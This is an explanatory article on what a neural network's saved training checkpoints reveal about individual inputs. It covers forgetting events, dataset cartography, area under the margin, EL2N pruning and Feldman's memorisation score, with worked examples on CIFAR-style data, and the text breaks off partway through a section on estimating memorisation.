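# What a neural network's training history reveals about a test input

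## What is a training trajectory, and what can be read from it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training by repeated passes over a collection of examples. If someone saves a copy of the network after each pass, they can later feed one input to all the copies in order and record their predictions. That sequence of predictions is the input's training trajectory. Two photographs can have different trajectories even if the finished network labels both "dog". The copies may predict "dog" for one photograph from the third copy onwards, but switch between "dog" and "cat" for the other until shortly before the end of training.

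Researchers first used such records to study which training examples a network learns early, which it later forgets, and which are probably mislabeled. More recently, they have applied them to inputs outside the training set, hoping to identify bad predictions by how much the network's output for an input fluctuated during training.

### How training produces a trajectory

Most of this work concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains for beginners how such a network works. The first layer takes in numbers that represent an image. Each later layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds biases and passes the result on, and the last layer holds one number per class. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Each training image comes with a label, which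 gives the correct class. The network is then tested on images not used in training to measure how well it has learned.

The numbers in the last layer, the logits, can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest value. People call these values probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a value of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

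A loss function measures how bad an output is, given the label. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which for a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the image shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a horse. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) explains that minimising this loss raises the probability of the correct class and lowers the others. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) defines a related quantity, the margin, as the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. In the example, the margin is +1 for the dog and −2 for the horse. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a margin near zero means a small change could flip the prediction.

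Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes minibatch stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses the next small batch of training images. The step computes the gradient, which is how the batch's average loss changes with each parameter, multiplies it by a small positive number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. In symbols, this is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, where θₜ is the parameters at step t, η is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient.

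An epoch is one full pass over the training set. With n images and batches of size M, it takes n/M updates (*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, 2018). CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 100 an epoch is 500 updates. The order of the images usually changes from epoch to epoch, so the last few updates of each epoch use a different random set of images. That alone can change the predicted class of an image close to the border between two classes.

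A checkpoint, also called an intermediate model or snapshot, is a copy of the network's parameters saved during training, often at the end of an epoch. An input's trajectory is the sequence of outputs the checkpoints produce for it. Each output may be the predicted class, all the probabilities or a loss. Computing the trajectory does not change the network. Eight checkpoints take eight times the storage of one network and eight times the computation of one prediction. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, say that developers usually throw intermediate models away, while Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, calls recording them an established practice, especially on shared computing clusters.

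The procedure is the same for a training image and a new one. However, training directly raises the probability of a training image's own label once per epoch, whereas a new image's probabilities change only as a side effect of updates on other images.

### One image over eight epochs

Take a classifier with three classes and a training run of eight epochs. The table gives made-up softmax probabilities for one image.

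| Epoch | Cat | Dog | Horse | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | cat |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | dog |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | dog |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | dog |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | cat |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | dog |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | dog |

Suppose the image shows a dog. The first correct epoch is then epoch 2. Toneva and colleagues define a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect prediction, and the image has two, between epochs 2 and 3 and between epochs 5 and 6. Their definition compares consecutive updates, and an epoch contains hundreds of updates. A count from checkpoints misses any forgetting event that is reversed before the next save, so two is a lower bound.

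*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses the mean of the true label's probability over the epochs, which it calls "confidence", and the standard deviation, which it calls "variability". The first name is confusing because "confidence" more often refers to the final network's highest probability. The eight dog probabilities add up to 4.80, so their mean is 0.60. Their squared differences from the mean average 0.056, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.24. Neither number is enough alone. For example, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.05 in every epoch has a standard deviation of zero but is wrong throughout.

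The final prediction, at epoch 8, is dog. The last checkpoint in the table with a different answer is epoch 6. The prediction stays the same from epoch 7 on, so epoch 7 is called the "iteration learned". It comes five epochs after the first correct answer. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) uses the last disagreement to decide when a model should decline to answer.

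Now suppose the same image shows a cat. The network's outputs do not change, but its final prediction, made with a probability of 0.95, is wrong.

| Measure | If it is a dog | If it is a cat | Needs the true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct epoch | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Forgetting events | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Mean true-label probability | 0.60 | 0.32 | yes |
| Spread of true-label probability | 0.24 | 0.20 | yes |
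| Last disagreement with final prediction | 6 | 6 | no |
| Iteration learned | 7 | 7 | no |
| Changes of predicted class | 5 | 5 | no |

The loss and the margin, as defined above, also need the label. Training data has labels, but inputs to a system in use don't, so only the measures that don't need labels can be computed for them. Rabanser raises this objection to applying the measures of Swayamdipta and colleagues to new inputs.

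The usual solution is to use the final network's prediction in place of the missing label. Gao and colleagues call the loss computed this way "synthetic loss". For the image in the table, it is −ln 0.40 = 0.92 at epoch 6 and −ln 0.95 = 0.05 at epoch 8, whether the image shows a dog or a cat. If it shows a cat, the true loss at epoch 8 is −ln 0.04 = 3.22, so the synthetic loss hides an error that the true loss would reveal.

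No label-free measure could tell the two cases apart, because the trajectories are identical. Such a measure can help only on average, if wrong predictions tend to have later or more frequent disagreements than right ones. Training the network still requires labels, and so does setting a cut-off that keeps the error rate below, say, 2%, which takes a batch of labelled images.

### Four kinds of troublesome input

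An input is misclassified if the network's final prediction differs from the true label. This depends on both the input and the particular network, so retraining from a different starting point will change the list of errors somewhat.

Ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the input. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being its label. For example, even a perfect expert could not settle whether a scrawled digit is a 4 or a 9 when it could be either, and more training would not help. Weiss and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a poorly trained network is uncertain about a clear image. Swayamdipta and colleagues, however, use "ambiguous" for any example where the probability a given model assigns to the true label varies a lot between epochs, whatever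 the cause.

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a source other than the one that produced the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training set is out-of-distribution, but the classifier may well label it correctly. A meerkat or a house number is also out-of-distribution, but it belongs to neither class, so any prediction is wrong.

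An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered images of stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs. Weiss and colleagues count adversarial examples as out-of-distribution inputs, but there is good reason to treat them separately, because the attacker designs the alteration to fool the network and may also design it to evade the detector.

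One input can belong to several of these categories at once. A successful adversarial example, for instance, is by definition also misclassified. Weiss and colleagues imagine a network that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If few training patients had implants, a scan that shows one is out-of-distribution. A scan with too little detail for a diagnosis is ambiguous. A scan can have both problems, and the network may also misclassify it. The right response depends on the category, because a human expert can reliably label the implant scan but can only estimate probabilities for the unclear one.

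The overlap also causes problems when researchers test their methods. Jaeger and colleagues object that many studies of out-of-distribution inputs are presented as attempts to catch a classifier's errors, but measure how well a method detects outliers. On such a test, a method scores higher for flagging the unfamiliar ape that the classifier labeled correctly, and lower for flagging an ordinary bear that the classifier mislabeled.

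### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags those above some threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rates the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalous inputs that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes the area more simply, as the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. For example, suppose the score is the epoch of the last disagreement, and three anomalous inputs score 7, 6 and 3 while four normal ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The anomalous input has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives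 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ties count as half, and they would be common with only eight possible epochs.

A detector in use needs a threshold, so its false rejection rate, the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly flags, matters. If 10,000 legitimate images arrive in a day and the detector flags 100 of them, the rate is 1%. Even at this low rate, if ten adversarial images arrive the same day and the detector catches them all, 100 of its 110 alarms are false. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how rare the anomalies are.

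In selective prediction, a model may abstain on inputs it would probably get wrong, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 images wrong. If it abstains on the 200 with the worst scores, its coverage is 80%, and if 24 errors remain among the other 800, the error rate on its answers falls from 8% to 3%. Coverage has to be read alongside the error rate, since a model can often reach a low error rate by answering very few inputs. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging the error rate over all thresholds, and they distrust AUROC for comparing methods that alter the classifier. Such a method changes which inputs count as errors, and can look good because its classifier makes mistakes that are easy to spot. Reading checkpoints doesn't change the final network, so two trajectory measures on the same network at least have the same errors to detect.

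Any trajectory measure should be compared with the highest softmax probability of the final network, which takes much less computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this probability as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. It requires one run of one network and no label, and inputs with low values are flagged. The value is a poor guide to how often the network is right, because the exponentials in the softmax formula magnify small differences. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. Inflated values can still rank inputs usefully, which is all a detector needs. The baseline value for the image in the table is 0.95, and the switch to "cat" at epoch 6 doesn't affect it.

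## How quickly is an example learned, and how often is it forgotten?

Researchers built the first trajectory measures to find images that a training set could do without and images with the wrong label. The main measures, published between 2018 and 2022, all require the label. They show how much we can learn about an example from its training history when we know the right answer, and how much of that history is noise from a single training run.

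### Counting forgetting events

Strictly, counting forgetting events means checking every training image after every update. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, that is 25 million predictions per epoch. Toneva and colleagues instead check an image only when it comes up in a batch, just before the network trains on it. Let aₜ be 1 if the network classifies the image correctly the t-th time it comes up, and 0 otherwise. Then

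forgetting events = number of times t with aₜ = 1 and aₜ₊₁ = 0

They call an image unforgettable if the network gets it right at some point and never gets it wrong after that. An image that the network never gets right also has no forgetting events, so they rank it as forgotten infinitely often. Otherwise the hardest images would rank with the easiest.

| Dataset | Training images | Unforgettable | Share |
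|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 55,012 | 91.7% |
| Permuted MNIST (pixels shuffled, the same way in every image) | 60,000 | 45,181 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 15,628 | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) | 50,000 | 3,809 | 7.6% |

The first three rows count only images that were unforgettable in all five of their training runs. Each run used a different random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the images.

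CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the network has fewer similar images to help it learn each one. The 36 images that the network forgot most often all appear in the training set twice under different labels, so no network can get both copies right at once. One picture is labeled both "girl" and "baby", for example, and another is labeled both "mouse" and "shrew".

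Some forgetting happens by chance. To estimate how much, Toneva and colleagues trained a second network with the first one's gradients shuffled, so that its updates had realistic sizes but meaningless directions. It forgot each CIFAR-10 image at most twice, and usually less than once on average. This control is fairly weak, because a network that learns nothing presumably classifies few images correctly and so has few to forget.

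Images that the network learns late also tend to be the ones it forgets, but the Spearman rank correlation between learning time and forgetting is only 0.56. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) The network first got many of the forgotten images right within three or four epochs.

### Averaging over the whole run

A forgetting count ignores how wrong each prediction was. The two measures in Swayamdipta and colleagues' dataset cartography use the probabilities instead. If pₑ(y) is the probability of the label y at epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

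confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y)

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y) − μ)²]

Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a "data map". Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, because the network learns them early and doesn't forget them. Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, so the network gets them wrong through almost all of training. Ambiguous examples have high variability. The map has no natural borders, and Swayamdipta and colleagues took the most extreme third of the data for each region. The map's shape is partly due to arithmetic. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so σ cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), and an example with confidence near 0 or 1 cannot have high variability. For the image from the eight-epoch table, with "dog" as its label, the limit is 0.49, about twice its actual variability.

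Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin instead. With zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the logit of class i at epoch t, and T epochs,

AUM = (1/T) Σₜ [ z_y⁽ᵗ⁾ − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ ]

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, so we can compute the margin from the earlier table. If the label is "dog", the margin is ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 at epoch 1 and ln(0.95/0.04) = 3.17 at epoch 8, and the AUM, which is the average over all eight epochs, is 0.84. If the label is "cat", every margin changes sign and the AUM is −0.84.

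The measure is based on the conflict between a wrong label and the correctly labeled examples. Suppose someone has labeled a picture of a bird "dog". Training on that picture once per epoch moves the network's output for it towards "dog", but training on thousands of correctly labeled birds in the same epoch moves it back towards "bird". The bird logit stays above the dog logit for most of the run, until the network memorizes the wrong label. Averaging the margin over epochs helps because margins at single epochs are erratic. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of a correctly labeled image and a mislabeled one, the margins crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

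### Telling a wrong label from a hard example

Mislabeled examples stand out in all of these measures. Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-10 random labels, and the network forgot those images more often than any others. None of them was unforgettable, and the network forgot the same images far less often when they had their original labels. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of some easy text examples and retrained, the examples moved to the low-confidence part of the map.

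However, correctly labeled but unusual images behave similarly during training. A rare breed of dog may also have a low AUM, and deleting it would remove an image the network needs. An AUM of zero doesn't work as a cut-off either. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, Pleiss and colleagues found that up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM.

They set a cut-off by deliberately mislabeling some images and measuring the AUMs of those images. With N training images in c classes, they pick N/(c+1) images at random and assign them to a made-up extra class. For their 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 4,090 move to an eleventh class. These images have nothing in common, so the network can only learn their label by memorizing them one by one. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of these images' AUMs, and any other image at or below it counts as mislabeled. Random labels from the ten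 real classes would work less well, because some would happen to correct an existing mistake.

Training stops at the first planned cut in the learning rate, roughly halfway through a normal run, because after that the network starts to memorise even the wrong labels. The procedure does not assess the planted images themselves, so it is repeated in a second half-length run with a different planted set. Together, the two runs take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

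Pleiss and colleagues then removed the flagged images and trained again. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, the test error fell from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained on only the correctly labeled images. On about 100,000 images from web searches, removing the 17.8% that were flagged cut the error from 21.4% to 19.8%. Even on ordinary CIFAR-100, removing 13% of the images lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Removal did not help on ImageNet, a large and carefully labeled photo collection, where the error went from 24.2% to 24.4%. A lower test error shows that removing the flagged images as a group helped, but not that every one of them was mislabeled. Some of those removed from CIFAR-100 may be merely ambiguous.

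The method fails if the mistakes are systematic. If 40% of bird pictures are labeled "dog" and the rest are labeled correctly, the network learns to give bird pictures about 60% "bird" and 40% "dog", so a mislabeled bird has a margin of only about ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The planted images have much lower margins, because the network gives the made-up class a probability of about 1/11. The cut-off is therefore too low, and most mislabeled birds pass. With 40% errors of this kind on CIFAR-10, cleaning lowered the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method reached 16.0%. Pleiss and colleagues doubt that such extreme cases are common in practice. That may be right for 40%, but human labelers confuse particular pairs of classes, so milder versions seem likely.

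A single cut-off can only sort images into two groups. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) extend planted examples to several types at once. They prepare sets of 250 training images, one set for each of six types: typical images, atypical images, images with random labels, images with added noise, pure noise with a random label, and out-of-distribution images. This needs no human annotation, because an existing score identifies the typical and atypical images and simple alterations produce most of the others. The network trains on these sets along with the rest of the data, and each image's losses at the end of every epoch form a curve.

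To classify another training image, the method treats its loss curve as a list of numbers and finds the 20 images of known type whose curves are closest by Euclidean distance. The estimated probability of each type is its share of those 20. If 14 of the neighbours have random labels and 6 are atypical, the image gets a probability of 0.70 of having a wrong label and 0.30 of being atypical.

On ImageNet, Siddiqui and colleagues checked this with further images of known type. The method was right about 82% of the time for the four types easiest to separate, and about 78% of the time with all types included. It often confused out-of-distribution images with random-label images, because their curves overlapped. No trajectory method can separate two types whose curves are the same. Siddiqui and colleagues normally include the known images in the training set, because the curves for these images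 can drift if the network does not train on them. In one experiment, on finding images from minority groups, they left the known images out to match the conditions at test time, and the method still did as well as or better than an existing one built for that task. It is therefore probably best to compare a new input with known images that the network did not train on either.

### What training can do without

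Easy examples are the obvious candidates for removal from a training set. Toneva and colleagues first tested whether training requires them by alternating between 5,000 unforgettable CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 that the network had forgotten at least once, for 20 epochs each. While the network trained on the forgettable images, it stayed accurate on the unforgettable ones. When it trained on the unforgettable images, its accuracy on the forgettable ones fell much more. Apparently the network can learn most of what it needs to classify the unforgettable images from the forgettable ones.

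They then deleted images in order of forgetting events, starting with the fewest, and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, they could delete 30% of the images with no noticeable loss of accuracy and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points. Deleting images at random hurt accuracy quickly. They could delete about 50% of permuted MNIST and 80% of MNIST before accuracy suffered. The datasets with larger shares of unforgettable images tolerated more deletion.

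Counting forgetting events, though, requires training the network first. The CIFAR-10 ranking became reasonably close to the final one after about 25 of 200 epochs, and settled after about 75. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that works earlier. They started from a bound on one image's influence. If an image is left out of an update, the speed at which the loss on any other image falls changes by at most a constant times the length of the omitted image's gradient. An image with a short gradient therefore can't have much influence at that step, but an image with a long gradient may also have little, because long gradients can cancel each other out.

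Computing a gradient for every image is expensive, but there is a shortcut. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest. If the gradients of the separate logits are about equally long and roughly at right angles to each other, the length of the full gradient is proportional to the length of this error vector. That gives the score EL2N:

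EL2N = E ‖p − y‖₂

The E is the average over training runs with different seeds. For a single run, the image in the earlier table scores 0.58 at epoch 2 if it is a dog (the errors are 0.35, −0.45 and 0.10) and 0.86 if it is a cat. The maximum score is √2, or about 1.41.

Paul and colleagues used scores from epoch 20 to remove the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of at most 1%. They averaged the scores over ten runs, which they describe as essential. The scores are therefore available early in each run, but computing them takes 200 epochs in total, as many as one complete training run in their setup.

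The original version of the paper also reported that gradient lengths measured before any training could identify the important images. That result was wrong because of a bug in a software library, as Kirsch found in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), and Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. The other results largely held up when Kirsch repeated the experiments.

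Keeping only the very hardest images is a mistake too. Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which part of the ranking they kept. The best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they randomised 10% of the labels. When they kept 50% of the data, leaving out the top images no longer helped. Similarly, Toneva and colleagues had found that deleting 5,000 images did more damage the more often the network had forgotten them, except at the very top of the ranking.

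Swayamdipta and colleagues retrained networks on different thirds of their text datasets. The most ambiguous third gave the best results on out-of-distribution test sets, followed by the hard third, and the easy third did poorly. But if the ambiguous subset was too small, training could fail completely, and replacing some of it with easy examples fixed that. So a network can do without easy examples only if enough other data remains.

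Paul and colleagues also tried three scores that do not use the label, including the distance between the network's probabilities and a uniform guess. None was clearly better than choosing images at random, even at epoch 20. This suggests that much of EL2N's usefulness comes from the label. It doesn't rule out label-free trajectory measures, because each score was computed at a single epoch and the task was pruning.

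### Do the scores agree, and do they repeat?

Early results seemed to show that these scores describe the data and hardly depend on the network. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between forgetting counts from different seeds, and of 0.98 between totals over two groups of five seeds. For cartography, the correlation between seeds was 0.75 or higher. Pleiss and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 for AUM between networks of different depth and design. Paul and colleagues pruned the data for one kind of network using EL2N scores from another, and did no worse than with scores from the same kind.

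Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed most of the measures above, along with several others. Once averaged over the runs, the scores agreed well, and every correlation between them was above 0.6. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, with nearly equal weight on every score. Kwok and colleagues interpret this as a shared notion of difficulty and conclude that a score that takes little compute can often replace one that takes much more.

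Scores from a few runs were much less dependable for individual images. Kwok and colleagues ranked the images twice, each time by their average score over five runs. Depending on the score, the median image moved by 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places, and some moved much further. If each ranking was used to split the dataset in half, 5–20% of the images changed halves. Scores for hard images varied most between runs, which is unfortunate because people mostly use these scores to find hard or mislabeled images.

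This conflicts less with the older results than it seems to. For a large dataset, a Spearman correlation of ρ implies a typical (root-mean-square) change in rank of √((1 − ρ)/6) times the dataset's size. With ρ = 0.98, that is 5.8%, or about 2,900 places among 50,000 images. So a ranking can be good enough for deleting the easiest third of the images but still be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular image is mislabeled.

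*Measured or Real?* (2026) computes EL2N at epoch 10 for eight seeds and finds that seed noise accounts for 45% of the variance of a single-seed score on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging ten runs reduces its share on CIFAR-10 to about 8%, which fits Paul and colleagues' insistence on ten.

Using more of the trajectory seems to help as well. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes a score called DUAL, compares scores from single runs with their average over five runs. EL2N and other snapshot scores correlated less well with that average than scores that follow the training history. DUAL, which follows the history, reached a correlation of about 0.95 after only 30 epochs. Each run makes up a fifth of the average it is compared with, which somewhat inflates all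 these correlations, including those for the snapshot scores.

Combining several measures from one run does not replace doing more runs. Kwok and colleagues tried the shared dimension as a score, and its ranking was about as unstable as those of the individual scores. Some measures also vary together across runs. A run with an unusually high forgetting count for an image also tends to learn that image late, so agreement between those two measures is weak confirmation.

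Sampling answers from a language model adds another source of noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning, where researchers grade a problem's difficulty by sampling a model's answers to it. Repeating the grading with the same checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models, so most of the apparent effect of the seed was sampling error. An image classifier does not have this problem because it normally gives the same output for the same input.

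Kwok and colleagues also revised the claim that difficulty is a property of the data. When they switched to another type of network, the scores of many images changed by more than seed noise could explain. For most of the scoring methods, the scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell without error whether a VGG or a ResNet, two common designs, had produced them. The images that distinguished the two designs were visibly harder than those whose scores stayed the same. Paul and colleagues' pruning results can still hold, because exchanging some borderline images hardly affects a training set of 25,000.

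A difficulty score also gives little information about why an example is difficult. The image may be mislabeled or the only one of its kind. One attempt to separate these causes is second-split forgetting, which records how soon a network forgets an example once it trains on other data. Another is the memorisation score, which compares networks trained with and without the example. Paul and colleagues found no visible correlation between the memorisation score and EL2N for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images.

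## Which examples does a network memorise, and can its training history show it?

A network has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label only because the example was in its training set. An example can be difficult without being memorised, since a network can take many epochs to learn an image that it would have classified correctly even without training on it. A single training run either includes the example or leaves it out, so its history contains, at best, indirect signs of memorisation.

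### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much networks can memorise by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label, which left nothing to learn except the labels themselves. They kept the labels fixed from epoch to epoch and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

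When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, training slowed only by a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

The networks have enough parameters for this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a two-layer network with 103,072 parameters would be enough, and the small Inception has 1,649,402. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable parameter values, but ordinary training did find them in the experiments.

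A neural network can reach perfect training accuracy even on randomly labeled images, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned general patterns or memorised its data. Classical theory attributes good test accuracy to limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this account doesn't apply to such networks, because those limits would cause many training errors on the random labels.

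In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that some real images are consistently easier for a network to learn than others, while noise inputs are all about equally hard. They trained a network for one epoch 100 times, with different starting parameters and image orders, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, it got many images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the error rates varied about as much as they would by chance.

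They then replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones and trained for longer. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set became high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. So the network learned the shared patterns first and most of the noise afterwards. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a plausible reason. Correctly labeled images of one class change the parameters in similar directions, while the gradients of randomly labeled images partly cancel out.

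The two phases overlap, though. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) found that when a network trained on data with noisy labels, most of the examples it learned late in training had correct labels. They conclude that the network learns difficult general patterns and noise at the same time. An example learned late may therefore be either difficult or mislabelled.

### A score for memorisation

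Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a formal definition. For a training procedure A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S without i]

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose someone trains 100 networks with the only picture of a rare dog breed and 100 without it. If 97 of the networks trained with the picture label it "dog", and 15 of those trained without it do, its score is 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82. The table compares this picture with four others, again with made-up numbers.

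| Training image | Predicts the label if trained on it | Predicts the label if not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Dog in an unusual pose, with many similar images | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Blurred animal, dog or cat, labeled "dog" | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Only dog of a rare breed | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Bird labeled "dog" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

A network may learn any of the last four examples late, but their scores range from 0.05 to 0.94. The rare dog and the mislabeled bird have similar scores, although only the dog is useful.

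Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if the score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. The expected value of the average score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24, so it must have memorised some of its labels.

### Why memorising can be necessary

Feldman argues that networks memorise because their predictions would be less accurate if they didn't. A class is a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and a great many rare. Bird photographs, for instance, come in many combinations of species, viewpoint and background. A training set of n images will contain some subpopulations exactly once. Memorising that one example should improve predictions on future images of the same kind if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, but is practically useless if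 it is far rarer. A learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so to memorise the useful examples it has to memorise the useless ones too.

In the simplest version of the model, where each subpopulation is a single repeated item, the cost of not doing so is

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen training examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of items that appear exactly once in the training set. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, with 50,000 items and n = 50,000 examples. τ₁ is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that guesses among ten classes on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47 = 0.07 to its error. This is considerable, since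 the lowest possible error is about 0.15.

The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabeled example is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better guess than that example's label. But if the training set contains many similar examples with the right label, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

Arpit and colleagues found evidence that seems to contradict this. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, memorised random labels much more slowly but did about as well on real data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reply that those networks still memorised many of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. Feldman also points to differentially private training, which strictly limits the effect of any one example. It lowered accuracy from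 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. But private training also adds noise, so lost memorisation may not account for the whole drop.

A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data, and that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents a more favourable view of memorising, and suggests that networks can also combine rare features they have memorised.

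### What networks memorise, and what it is worth

Estimating the score directly with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs without each example, or n/σ² runs for n examples. For 50,000 images and σ = 0.1, that is five million runs.

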